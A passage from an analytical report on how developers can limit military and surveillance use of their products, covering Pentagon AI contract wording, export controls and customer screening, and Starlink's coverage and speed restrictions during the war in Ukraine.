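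OpenAI's original wording was weaker. It prohibited "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", so an agency with any internal rules could have said that its monitoring was constrained, or argued that information on open sale isn't private. After criticism, OpenAI announced additional language on 2 March 2026 that prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans and expressly includes the use of "commercially acquired personal or identifiable information". The new terms appear to prohibit the protest search, and they are clearer about bought data than Anthropic's short phrase.

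Some gaps remain. The main sentence bans only surveillance that the government conducts "intentionally". Tillipman warns that an agency might describe information about Americans as an incidental result of a broader task, such as searching the same records for foreign agents. The sentence also begins "Consistent with applicable laws", so it may ban nothing the law allows. "U.S. persons" generally means citizens and permanent residents, so a foreign student at the same protest would have less protection.

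In Google's contract, The Next Web reports, the two sides agree that the system "should not be used for" autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the country. The same sentence adds a condition, "without appropriate human oversight and control". Lawyers could argue about whether the oversight condition applies to surveillance as well as weapons. If it does, the agency could run the protest search as long as somebody supervised it.

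### Testing the clauses on a supervised weapon

Suppose a drone chooses a target from its camera images and attacks ten seconds later unless an operator presses a stop button. The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, would class it as an autonomous weapon despite the stop button, because it can select and attack targets without further human input. The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires testing, senior review in many cases, and a design that allows "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". An "all lawful uses" clause would therefore allow the drone if it passed the Pentagon's process.

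Anthropic's exception might allow it too, because the company objected only to *fully* autonomous weapons, and a customer could say that a weapon someone can stop isn't fully autonomous. The wording leaves this open, but Anthropic's reason for the exception was that its models weren't reliable enough, which suggests it would object if ten seconds were too short to check the target.

OpenAI's public red line is that nobody may use its technology to direct autonomous weapons. Its contract is narrower, barring the Pentagon from using the system to "independently direct" such weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy "requires human control". Since the Pentagon's directive calls for appropriate judgment but doesn't require a person to approve each target, the ban may not apply to this drone. OpenAI's cloud-only design might still keep the model off the drone.

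Of the three, only Google's wording mentions "target selection", so it plainly covers what the drone does. But it applies only to target selection without appropriate oversight, and the Pentagon could say that the operator with the button provides that oversight.

| Wording | Protest search using bought data | Drone with a stop button |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's named exceptions | Probably prohibited | Unclear; depends on "fully" |
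| "All lawful uses" alone | Allowed where the law allows it | Allowed if it passes Pentagon review |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| OpenAI, with the March addition | Prohibited if deliberate, unless the law limits the ban | Probably allowed |
| Google, April 2026 | Possibly allowed with human oversight | Probably allowed |

A developer could avoid some of these arguments by describing the act it objects to. A surveillance clause could prohibit an agency from searching records about people in the United States, however it got the records, unless it is already investigating those people individually. A weapons clause could require a person to approve each target before an attack. Clauses like these are easier to apply, but they would need exceptions because they also rule out uses that many developers would accept. The surveillance clause would prohibit searching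 phone records to find people missing after a flood, and the weapons clause would apply to a ship's defensive guns, which may have to fire at incoming missiles before anyone can approve each target.

Borrowing a definition from government policy creates a different risk, because the government can rewrite the policy. OpenAI says its contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today, so later changes wouldn't loosen it. In Washington Technology, Tillipman finds only limited support for this claim in the published extract. The extract gives the date of the directive it cites, but whether that ties the contract to the 2023 version depends on wording that OpenAI hasn't released.

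### Who has to obey the terms

There may be several contracts between a developer and a military end user, each binding only the parties that signed it. Anthropic's platform partners had agreed to its usage policy for the Pentagon. Tillipman notes that when a model reaches the field through an integrator, the contract between the integrator and the developer may govern its use. A ban reaches the end user only if every company in between repeats it in its own contract.

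An integrator's customer and supplier may demand conflicting terms. In March 2026, the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the US government's civilian buying, proposed a clause giving agencies an irrevocable licence to use a contractor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The clause would have overridden the supplier's commercial terms. Baker Botts, a law firm, gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company would have had to guarantee that its AI supplier complied with the clause, but its agreement with that supplier was a standard online form it couldn't negotiate.

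After objections from industry, GSA dropped the broad licence. Its June draft limits the government to the purposes of the particular contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The draft also sets out separate duties for developers, hosts, integrators and companies that deliver the finished service, and the main contractor has to pass these on. This could help developers, because an agency that buys a tool for sorting benefit claims couldn't simply use it for something else. But these duties are mostly the government's requirements for its suppliers, so a developer still has to negotiate its own bans on certain uses at each step.

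### Proving a breach and getting a remedy

To prove a breach, a developer has to show what the customer did and that the contract prohibited it. The first is very hard on a classified network, and the difficulty of the second depends on the contract's wording. With a named exception, the developer needs to show only that the use fits the description. Under OpenAI's terms, it may also have to show that the government acted intentionally, and perhaps that the government broke the law.

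Repeating the law in a contract still has some value. OpenAI generally couldn't sue over a violation of other people's Fourth Amendment rights, which protect against unreasonable searches. But as Tillipman points out in Washington Technology, it could treat the same conduct as a breach of its contract.

Google may have little to enforce. The words "should not" can express a shared expectation without creating a duty. eWeek's *Google's New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over 'Irreparable Damage'* also reports that the contract gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". Critics quoted there consider the safeguards largely symbolic, which seems right given the reported wording.

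Even a developer that can prove its case will usually get a remedy late. In a dispute under an ordinary federal contract, the contractor typically has to keep working and claim money afterwards, and Tillipman says a decision may take months or years. Other Transactions fall outside that system, so a developer has only the remedies it negotiated. Money is also a poor remedy for this kind of breach. If the Pentagon pays its bills but uses a model to track protesters, the developer has hardly lost anything, and the protesters who are harmed aren't parties to the contract. Termination can prevent further misuse if the developer can withdraw the system, although some government contracts bar a provider from cutting service.

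A court can normally order a copyright infringer to stop, but not when the infringer is the US government. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, the copyright owner's only remedy is to sue the government for money in the Court of Federal Claims, and the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *27.201-1 General* confirms that "There is no injunctive relief available". The owner can't recover legal fees either, according to the copyright scholar William Patry, cited in Knowledge Ecology International's *Willam Patry on U.S. government use of copyrighted works*. If Henderson and Lemley are right that copyright doesn't protect model weights, an AI developer would have no copyright claim to money for the government's use of them.

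The statute also protects integrators, because a copyright owner can't sue a contractor for infringement that the government authorised. *Immunities and Defenses for Government Contractors, Part 2* (2026) explains that a contracting officer's instructions usually imply this authorisation.

A technical lock may not help much either. Mark Davenport, an Air Force sergeant, wrote a personnel program with a built-in expiry date, and a company later altered the code for the government to keep it running. Blueport, which had acquired the rights to the program, sued for copyright infringement and for breaking the lock (Loeb & Loeb, 2008). The courts dismissed both claims because the government hadn't given up its immunity from them. The copyright claim failed under an exception for works by government employees who could influence the government's use of them, which wouldn't apply to an outside developer.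 The ruling on the lock would apply, so such a lock gives a developer less legal protection against the US government than against a private customer.

Section 1498 covers only patents and copyright, so a developer can still sue an integrator for breaking a contract. Such a suit may be the developer's best chance of enforcing a restriction, because the integrator is a private company without the government's immunity. The two could also agree in advance on a payment for each breach, so the developer wouldn't have to prove a financial loss. An integrator would have good reason to refuse this, since it would be paying for its military customer's decisions.

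## Screening customers and complying with export controls

A developer has the most leverage over a customer before the sale, when it can ask questions, wait for answers and say no without having to prove a breach. Governments also require some checks through export control laws, under which a developer needs a licence before sending listed goods, software or knowledge to certain countries, to certain users or for certain uses. Screening can work when a company has a few large customers. It is much weaker against thousands of cheap online accounts, and it can't work for a public download, because there is no buyer to check. Export law is also limited because it mostly targets buyers that the developer's own government distrusts, who may not be the ones the developer wants to refuse.

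### How to check a buyer

A seller usually begins by comparing the buyer's name, address and directors with business registers and governments' lists of restricted parties. Exporters need a licence to send certain US goods and software to the foreign organisations on the Entity List, the best-known American list. A front company can easily take a new name, so its people and orders may reveal it sooner. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, the US government's "Know Your Customer" guidance, gives two such red flags: a new customer whose senior managers overlap with those of a listed organisation, and a new customer that asks for a product designed for a former customer now on the list.

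The seller then checks who owns the buyer. In September 2025, BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company in which listed organisations together own at least half, directly or indirectly. If one listed company owns 30% of a buyer and another owns 25%, the restrictions would apply because their combined share is 55%. BIS suspended the rule after six weeks, initially for a year (BIS, 2025), and its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. A developer can still apply the same ownership test voluntarily.

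A seller also needs to check the buyer's stated use. ACSS's *Export Controls Risk Management for Financial Institutions* (2025), a checklist from an association of sanctions specialists, recommends using questionnaires, documents and direct inquiries to verify the end user, the end use and the final destination. With software, the quantity ordered can show that the stated use is implausible. Suppose a company with 40 employees says it runs a call centre and wants to transcribe two million hours of calls a month. Its staff could spend only about 6,400 hours a month on the phone, so most of the recordings must come from somewhere else. BIS gives a similar example of a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers.

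Resellers make screening harder because the seller may never speak to the end user. The seller can ask the reseller to name the end user, confirm the order with that organisation directly, and put the same restrictions in the resale contract. BIS treats it as a red flag when a freight company appears as the final destination, or when a distributor orders equipment that the supplier would normally customise for the end user.

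Under BIS guidance, a seller that notices a red flag should ask questions and then reassess all the information. If there is an innocent explanation, it can go ahead. Otherwise it should drop the sale or put the facts to BIS, usually by applying for a licence. Without a red flag, the seller can generally take the customer's word without verifying it. But it can't deliberately avoid learning relevant facts, for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the product. MassPoint's *BIS Guidance Financial Institutions* quotes the legal definition of "knowledge", which includes awareness that something is highly probable and which investigators can infer from a person's "willful avoidance of facts".

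A company can meet these fairly low standards by paying attention to what it happens to hear, but a developer that wants to keep its product out of surveillance has to seek out information about how customers will use it. This is easiest before signing a contract, and Microsoft has recently added new checks at that stage.

A customer can also change owners or find a new use for a product after passing the first check. Crowell & Moring's *New BIS Guidance Continues Trend of Enhanced EAR Compliance Expectations* reports that BIS recommends real-time screening and monitoring after transactions, although that advice is for banks. The government also sometimes warns companies directly. JD Supra's *BIS issues guidance on addressing diversion risk* describes "red flag" letters, which warn a company that a customer may have illegally passed on the same type of item before. According to Sandler, Travis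 & Rosenberg's *Avoid Export Diversion to Russia with Enhanced Screening*, "supplier list" letters name risky foreign parties that appear on no public screening list. A company that has received such a letter can hardly claim later that it saw no sign of risk, but outsiders may not know that the letter exists.

### How Blue Coat's equipment reached Syria

Blue Coat Systems, a Californian company, made devices that filter web traffic. Offices and schools used them to block unsuitable websites, but governments could also use them to censor the internet and record what people tried to read. American law prohibited selling them to Syria without a licence.

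In 2011, while Syria's government was violently suppressing protests, the activist group Telecomix published logs from Blue Coat devices running on Syrian networks. The company then acknowledged that at least 13 of its devices were in the country. It said it had shipped them to a distributor in Dubai, believing they were going to a government ministry in Iraq.

American investigators concluded that the distributor, Computerlinks FZCO, knew the equipment was for Syria but told Blue Coat it was for Iraq and Afghanistan. Computerlinks agreed in 2013 to pay $2.8 million to settle the case.

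This sale could easily have passed an ordinary check. The distributor was a real business, and a ministry is a plausible buyer for filtering equipment. A call to the ministry might have exposed the lie. Blue Coat could also have located the devices after the sale, because they sent routine status messages to its servers, and the internet addresses on those messages could have shown where they were. The company said it didn't monitor where the messages came from. That isn't obviously the wilful blindness BIS warns against, but it meant activists found the devices before Blue Coat did. Some proposals for location checks in AI chips would have manufacturers look for this kind of evidence.

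### Why most flags are false alarms

Blue Coat could have investigated one suspicious distributor in some depth. A company that sells online accounts has to choose which customers to investigate that closely, and the arithmetic makes that choice difficult. The numbers in this example are invented.

A hypothetical company has 100,000 customers, 50 of which are fronts for an army. Its screening process catches 80% of the fronts and wrongly flags 2% of the other customers.

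| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military fronts | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Other customers | 1,999 | 97,951 | 99,950 |
| All customers | 2,039 | 97,961 | 100,000 |

The check finds 40 fronts and misses 10. It also flags 1,999 innocent customers, so only about one flag in 51 is right. The check is still useful, because a flagged customer is about 39 times as likely to be a front as a customer picked at random. But a company that closed every flagged account would mostly close innocent customers' accounts, and spending half an hour investigating each flag would take more than a thousand hours of staff time.

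If the company ran a second check on only the flagged customers, with the same error rates and with mistakes unrelated to those of the first, it would confirm 32 of the 40 fronts and wrongly flag about 40 of the innocent customers. Four in nine of the remaining flags would then be right, a much higher share than after the first check, but the company would have missed 18 fronts instead of 10.

The company could also check only the riskiest customers. If 1,000 customers wanted to transcribe phone calls in bulk, and 25 of the fronts were among them, the original check would find 20 of those fronts and wrongly flag about 20 other customers, so about half of the flags would be right. The 25 fronts outside the group would go unchecked, so this works only if the company has guessed correctly how fronts behave.

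A catch rate of 80% is probably too high for fronts run by an intelligence agency, which can study the check and prepare a convincing business to pass it. Companies rarely know their true rate because they can't count the fronts they miss. A company's claim that it screens all its customers is therefore weak assurance to an outsider unless the company can describe what it checks and what it does when a customer is flagged.

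### What export lists cover

Export controls start with lists of technical descriptions. If a product matches one, the seller needs a licence to export it to certain destinations, whoever the buyer is. Many countries base their lists on the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement among 42 states, each of which makes its own licensing decisions.

In December 2013, after reports that Western companies had sold surveillance tools to repressive governments, the members added entries on intrusion software and internet surveillance systems to the control list. Intrusion software evades or defeats a device's defences to take data or change how the device works. The intrusion software entry mainly covers the systems that create, deliver or control such software. It leaves out the software itself, because otherwise someone who crossed a border with an infected phone could be exporting illegally.

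The surveillance entry is very narrow. It covers only systems that work at the scale of a national internet backbone, extract and index the content of traffic, search it by details such as a name or email address, and map a person's relationships. The call-search system described earlier lets an analyst search by phone number, but it works on recordings that another system has collected, so it would probably fall outside the entry.

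Security researchers objected strongly to the intrusion entry because they feared that it would cover ordinary tools for testing networks, and that they might need a licence to warn a foreign company about a flaw in its software. The EU adopted both entries at the end of 2014. The United States published a draft in 2015, abandoned it after the objections, and helped negotiate exemptions in 2017 for reporting flaws and responding to attacks. The US version of the intrusion controls took effect in March 2022. The entries are still in force in late 2026, but they will be hard to update because Wassenaar makes decisions by consensus and Russia is a member.

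### Controls on the use and the user

Governments can't list every harmful product in advance, so they also control some unlisted products based on who will use them and why. Article 5 of EU Regulation 2021/821, in force since September 2021, does this for cyber-surveillance items. An exporter needs a licence if its national authority informs it that an item may be intended for internal repression or for serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the exporter's own checks reveal such a purpose, it must tell the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Member states can also require a licence when an exporter has grounds to suspect such a purpose.

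Article 5 of the EU's dual-use regulation is the export rule that comes closest to what many reluctant developers want, since it concerns the people under surveillance and applies to buyers in any country outside the EU, though not to sales within it. It's still in force, and official guidelines have been available since 2024. But it wouldn't cover a general transcription model, even if the exporter knew that a secret police force wanted it, because the model wasn't designed for covert surveillance.

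The American rules depend more on the country. BIS's *§ 744.21 Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'* requires a seller to get a licence for any item subject to US export rules if the seller knows that the item is for a military use or user in Russia or Belarus. For China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Venezuela, the requirement covers only a shorter list of items. "Military end users" include armed forces, national police, many intelligence bodies and any organisation whose work is intended to support military uses. BIS publishes the names of some, but a seller must judge whether an unlisted organisation in one of these countries qualifies. When a seller applies for a licence, BIS starts from the presumption that it will refuse.

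A stricter BIS rule, *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, requires a licence for any item subject to the export rules if the seller knows that it is for military intelligence in countries including China and Russia. A company would therefore need a licence to sell ordinary transcription software to a Chinese signals-intelligence unit, but might not need one to sell it to a Chinese military hospital unless the software was on the shorter list.

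BIS (2024) proposed new controls on facial recognition and on Americans' support for foreign security agencies. BIS said the full package would also restrict exports to the intelligence agencies of more than 40 countries. These proposals have not taken effect.

None of the American rules would help a developer that objects to having the Pentagon as a customer, and they would do very little for one that objects to an allied agency such as Israel's Unit 8200. The rules also change with diplomacy. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) observes that the government has increasingly used export controls as a tool of foreign policy rather than mainly for national security. A developer that treats compliance with export law as its ethical standard is therefore letting its government set that standard.

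### The encryption dispute and the exemption for publication

Export rules have much less effect on anything a developer publishes. This is due in large part to a fight over encryption in the 1990s, when American law classed strong encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it.

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting messages and files. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. The US government opened a criminal investigation into whether he had exported a munition, and dropped it in January 1996 without charging him.

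MIT Press had meanwhile published PGP's source code as a book. An older version of the Commerce Department's rules, reproduced in *Code of Federal Regulations (alpha)*, exempted "a printed book or other printed material" containing encryption code but controlled the same code on a disk. Anyone abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program, as volunteers in Europe did with a later version of PGP.

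Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, challenged the rules more directly. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish the code with a paper explaining it, but the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing in *Bernstein v. United States* that source code is speech and that the government was making him ask permission to speak.

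A federal judge ruled for Daniel Bernstein in 1996, and a Ninth Circuit panel agreed 2–1 in May 1999. The appeals court then withdrew that decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing, the government relaxed its rules to let people publish encryption source code online after notifying it. The case ended in 2003 without a binding appellate ruling. Another appeals court had held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code, but it didn't decide whether the export rules were constitutional. *Bernstein* is thus a weaker precedent than its fame suggests, and the exemption for encryption code came as much from a change in government policy as from the courts.

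The wider exemption for published material already existed, and the dispute brought encryption code largely within it. According to *§ 734.7 Published*, in the US government's online regulations (eCFR), the export rules don't apply to unclassified software or technology that someone has made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website or submitting a paper to an open conference is enough. The exemption covers ArduPilot's code and most of the computer-vision research described earlier, so the Chinese military can read or download such work without anyone needing an American licence.

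The government can make exceptions, however. It still applies the rules to some published encryption software and to files that a computer-controlled machine can use to make a gun. Governments could try to treat certain AI models like the gun files, but they would have to define which models are dangerous and defend the restriction against a court challenge like Bernstein's.

The exemption also creates an awkward incentive to publish models openly rather than restrict access. The rules don't cover a model posted for everyone, but they may cover one shared only with approved researchers who are forbidden to pass it on. Restricted sharing often needs no export licence either, because most ordinary software isn't on a strict control list. But the developer has to check this for each recipient, which is much more work than uploading a file. It is less clear how the rules treat a model released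 under a RAIL or similar licence that restricts its use.

### Downloads and remote access

Making unpublished software available for download abroad can count as an export. The BIS rule on encryption software requires anyone who puts controlled code online to take "precautions adequate to prevent unauthorized transfer". But a download doesn't pass through customs, and nobody fills in a form with the recipient's address. In practice, developers have to screen recipients themselves, with much less information than customs officers have.

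Remote access has been an even larger gap in export controls. Export law has covered hosted models the least, even though hosting gives a developer the most control over its model. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that its rules didn't cover renting out computing power over a network. It also held that a company hosting software on an American server wasn't exporting it to foreign users, provided they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

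Sanctions can still prohibit hosting companies from serving particular people or countries, and Americans need a licence to support certain foreign military-intelligence bodies even when they export nothing. The table applies these rules to the call-search system's transcription software and to the interception equipment that supplies its recordings.

| What the supplier does | Who gets it | Likely position in late 2026 |
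|---|---|---|
| Publishes the software for anyone to download | Anyone | Outside US export rules |
| Sells an unpublished copy from the US | Chinese military intelligence | Needs a licence |
| Sells the same copy from the US | An allied intelligence agency | Usually needs no licence if the software is unlisted |
| Hosts the software on an American server | Chinese military intelligence | Probably no export, but the rule on Americans' support may require a licence |
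| Sells covert interception equipment from the EU | A police force outside the EU | Needs a licence if listed; otherwise Article 5 may apply |

### The US rule on model weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the United States tried to control AI models directly. The AI Diffusion Rule required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. BIS limited the weights control to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", so it didn't cover weights that a developer had already published. The text in Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* shows that the weights control also applied to some weights produced outside the United States.

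The rule would have made it illegal to send a leading company's private weights to many foreign buyers without a licence, which a contract can't do. It would have done little about open models like Llama, or about foreign customers who used a hosted model without receiving the weights. Theft would also have remained a risk, because thieves would have ignored the licence requirement.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the rule. Two days before that, the Trump administration announced that it wouldn't enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive". The rule remained legally in effect, according to a May 2026 decision by GAO, Congress's audit office, titled *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). GAO also concluded that the announcement was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress. By then,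 BIS had sent a replacement for White House review on 26 February 2026 and withdrawn it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

BIS removed its export control on model weights on 19 November 2026, in an interim rule that rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). No American export control now applies specifically to model weights, but the general rules on military users could still apply if, for example, a company sent unpublished weights to the Russian army.

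The new rule deals with remote access instead. BIS (2026) said it wanted to stop buyers from getting round chip controls by renting computers in other countries. Sellers now need a licence to export advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies from Macau or from countries under a US arms embargo, including China. A company counts if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of these places. Data centres that already provide such access have 90 days to obtain a licence.

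"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 H100s. That many chips could easily transcribe intercepted calls in bulk but are far too few to train a leading model quickly, so the rule does more to slow a rival's AI industry than to prevent surveillance.

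It also makes customer screening more important, because a data centre has to know who ultimately owns the companies that rent its computers. A January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, published in the Federal Register, goes further and requires the recipient to run its own "rigorous" customer checks as a condition of the licence. A Chinese company therefore has to keep American chips away from users such as the Chinese military, and the American seller may have no good way to check whether it does.

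The November rule presumably uses the location of a customer's headquarters because it is easier to check than the customer's intentions. But this means that a Chinese toy manufacturer counts towards the limit, while a military front company with an office in Dubai doesn't count until someone discovers its hidden owner.

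## Building limits and monitoring into the product

Even if a front company passes a seller's checks, some products stop working for the wrong user or in the wrong place. The developer can arrange this by keeping a connection to the product or by building a rule into it before the sale. The main difficulty is that the developer cares about what the product is used for, but these limits respond only to what the product can measure, such as its position or the wording of a request.

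| Limit | What triggers it | What the developer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Geographic limit | The device's position | Who is holding the device |
| Speed limit | How fast the device is moving | Whether it is on an attack drone or an interceptor |
| Device registration | A device number missing from an approved list | Whether the registered owner is the real user |
| Remote shut-off | An order from the developer | Whatever it didn't know when it gave the order |
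| Trained refusal | The content of a request | Who is asking, and why |
| Automatic detection | Patterns across requests and accounts | What users with ordinary-looking requests are doing |

### Starlink's coverage decisions in 2022

Starlink is SpaceX's satellite internet service. Its terminals don't work without SpaceX's satellites, so the company keeps control of the service even after a terminal changes hands. SpaceX can identify each terminal and knows roughly where it is, so it can restrict service by location, speed or individual device.

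Ukraine's army came to depend on Starlink soon after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, first for communications and later for steering drones. In September 2022, SpaceX's control over coverage affected Ukrainian operations in two places, and people often confuse the two.

The better-known episode concerned Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014. Walter Isaacson wrote in his 2023 biography of Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, that Musk had ordered engineers to disable coverage there during a Ukrainian attack on the Russian fleet. Musk replied that coverage had never been on, and that he had refused a request to activate it because doing so would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson then corrected his account.

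The other episode became public only in 2025. Three people familiar with the matter said that Musk told a senior engineer to cut coverage near Beryslav, where Ukrainian forces were trying to encircle Russian troops, according to Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. Brovko recounts that SpaceX staff deactivated at least a hundred terminals, and drones and artillery units lost the connection they relied on. Reuters (2025) reports that Ukrainian officials made panicked calls to the Pentagon during the outage and got few explanations. SpaceX called the reporting inaccurate, according to Particle.news' *New Reports Reveal Musk Ordered Starlink Blackout During Ukraine Counteroffensive*.

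The Kherson account rests on unnamed sources and the company has denied it, so it is less certain than the Crimea refusal, which Musk confirmed. If true, it is also more serious, because the troops at Beryslav would have lost a connection their plans depended on in the middle of an operation, whereas Ukraine had no working service in Crimea to lose. But the Crimea refusal affected a battle too. A company that decides where a military network reaches takes some part in the war even when it leaves coverage unchanged.

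### Registering terminals to stop Russian use

SpaceX never officially sold Starlink in Russia and blocked the service on Russian territory. But Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes reports from 2024 that Russian troops in occupied Ukraine were using terminals brought in through third countries under the names of front men. The block did little to stop this, because SpaceX had to keep the service running near the front line for Ukraine. A smuggled terminal therefore started working as soon as it approached the Ukrainian border, according to Euromaidan Press (2026).

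By late 2025, Russian units were attaching satellite terminals to attack drones, which let pilots steer them in real time and made them hard to jam. According to Carnegie, these drones could reach up to 80 km behind the lines, while The Insider mentions videos of strikes 50 to 250 km from the front. The Insider's *No connection* says that Ukraine turned to SpaceX after Russian drone operators greatly expanded their use of its satellite service.

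The first countermeasure was a speed limit. By 31 January 2026, Starlink was cutting off terminals that moved faster than 90 km/h. This was a sensible way to single out drones, since a terminal in a dugout doesn't move and a truck near the front seldom goes that fast. Ukraine's own drones got an exemption through special accounts for Starshield, the version of Starlink that SpaceX sells to governments and armed forces. On 1 February, Musk posted that the steps against unauthorised Russian use seemed to "have worked", as TechSpot reports.

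The speed limit did not affect Russian terminals on the ground, so Ukraine also introduced a whitelist, a list of approved devices. Users register a terminal by submitting its identifying numbers through a government app or by other routes; 24 Канал's *В Украине упростили регистрацию Starlink с помощью нового KFV-номера* (2026) describes which numbers the app accepts. On 5 February SpaceX cut off terminals that had not been registered in Ukraine, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research institute. With a whitelist, nobody has to find the smuggled terminals, because legitimate users identify themselves and every other device stops working. Ukrainian units risked being cut off too if they missed the deadline, but Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to the defence minister, said that the vast majority had registered in time.

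A source in Ukraine's General Staff soon said that the Starlink block had disrupted Russian command and led to fewer attacks in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). Ukraine's Stratcom Center went further and claimed that Russian assault operations had stopped, according to TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions*. Between 11 and 15 February, Ukrainian forces retook 201 square kilometres in what The Insider calls their most successful offensive since the summer of 2023.

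The registration scheme probably contributed to that advance. Russian war bloggers also complained about the cutoff, so the evidence of disruption doesn't come only from Ukraine. It is much harder to say how much the scheme contributed, because Ukraine chose when and where to attack, and nobody knows how the same attack would have gone against troops with working terminals. The advantage may also have been brief. OSW reports that Russian forces relied mainly on traditional communications for several days, and that by 9 February they had begun mass deliveries of their own satellite terminals.

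Registration has the same weakness as customer screening, because the list contains names and device numbers but doesn't show who is using the device. In November 2026, Regionews.UA's *Понад 160 Starlink для армії РФ* (2026) reported that two Ukrainians, paid by Russian handlers, had registered more than 160 terminals for the Russian army in the names of Ukrainian citizens, including minors. Russia once relied on thousands of smuggled terminals, according to TechSpot, far more than were registered in this scheme. The scheme also required paid accomplices inside Ukraine, whom police could look for. This suggests that the whitelist made access harder, although the number of detected terminals doesn't show how many undetected ones still work.

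### The same limit, applied to Ukraine

On the night of 14 October 2026, Ukrainian drones with Starshield accounts began losing their connections in flight. Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) reports that connections dropped at speeds from 72 to 161 km/h, depending on the unit and the type of drone. Meduza's *How Ukraine's military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that several operations failed. The Starshield accounts were meant to exempt Ukraine's forces from the speed limit aimed at Russia, so someone had apparently withdrawn or narrowed the exemption.

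The restriction hampered strikes on Russian supply lines in occupied territory. It also hampered the drones that carry supplies to soldiers at the front and Ukraine's interceptors, which shoot down incoming attack drones, according to Ravid (2026), in *Speed restrictions on Musk's Starlink lifted in Ukraine, defense ministry says*. An interceptor has to fly faster than its target, so a speed limit affects it at least as badly as it affects a bomber.

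Accounts conflict over who gave the order. In a Reuters report carried by the Straits Times, *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), two US officials and a Western official said it came from the White House, which wanted Ukraine to stop bombing Russian oil refineries. A senior US official said the president had made no such request. Musk said the US government owns and controls Starshield, so any limits were up to the military or the president. Five days later, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Musk had ordered the slowdown himself after discussing it with Trump. Reuters said in *Musk ordered slowdown of Starlink service used by Ukraine’s military, WSJ reports* (2026) that it couldn't immediately verify this.

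On 24 October Musk acknowledged that SpaceX had throttled Starlink, according to CBS News' *Ukraine says Starlink speeds restored as Elon Musk admits SpaceX throttled service* (2026). He said that Ukraine's military had broken the terms of the commercial service by using it for offensive drone strikes, and that SpaceX had closed "that loophole". Ukrainian officials disputed this, according to AP's *Ukraine disputes Elon Musk's claim that its military violated Starlink's terms* (2026).

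Musk's explanation is not very convincing. He said the commercial service was for "civilian or defensive use", but the terms quoted by Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk says Ukraine broke Starlink rules with drone strikes*, describe Starlink as "not designed or intended" for either offensive or defensive weaponry. That wording reads more like a disclaimer than a ban. The restriction also affected interceptors, which are defensive weapons. Ravid reports that Ukraine uses Starshield for offensive purposes, so a breach of the civilian terms wouldn't explain a limit on the military service.

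The speed limit couldn't directly protect Russian refineries, if that was the aim. Kirill Lyukov, who works on drones for a Ukrainian charity, told Militarnyi that Starlink doesn't work over Russian territory. Ukraine had earlier asked for American approval to use it there, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Sought Trump’s Approval to Use Starlink on Russian Territory, Zelenskyy Says*. The limit could still put pressure on Ukraine, and President Zelensky saw it as retaliation for the refinery strikes.

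Ukraine's defence ministry said on 24 October that full service had returned, with stable connections above 400 km/h. Less than three weeks later, Zelensky complained of a systematic limit of 161 km/h. A SpaceX official told Altman, "This is false", and said that nothing had changed (Altman, 2026, *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin*). Altman couldn't verify either account. A drone crew can measure the speed at which its connection drops, but it would need the operator's records to find out whether anyone set a limit and who ordered it.

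The speed control that stopped Russian drones in January also impeded Ukraine's air defences in October. A developer probably can't build a shut-off that works only against enemies, because somebody has to decide who the enemy is. But it can make the shut-off less arbitrary, for example by naming in the contract who may order a restriction, promising notice, and giving the customer a record of each change. Ukrainian officials say they got no warning in October. Notice would be harder to promise when a customer is abusing the service, but it seems a reasonable default for an army using the service to stop missiles and drones.

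### DJI's geofencing

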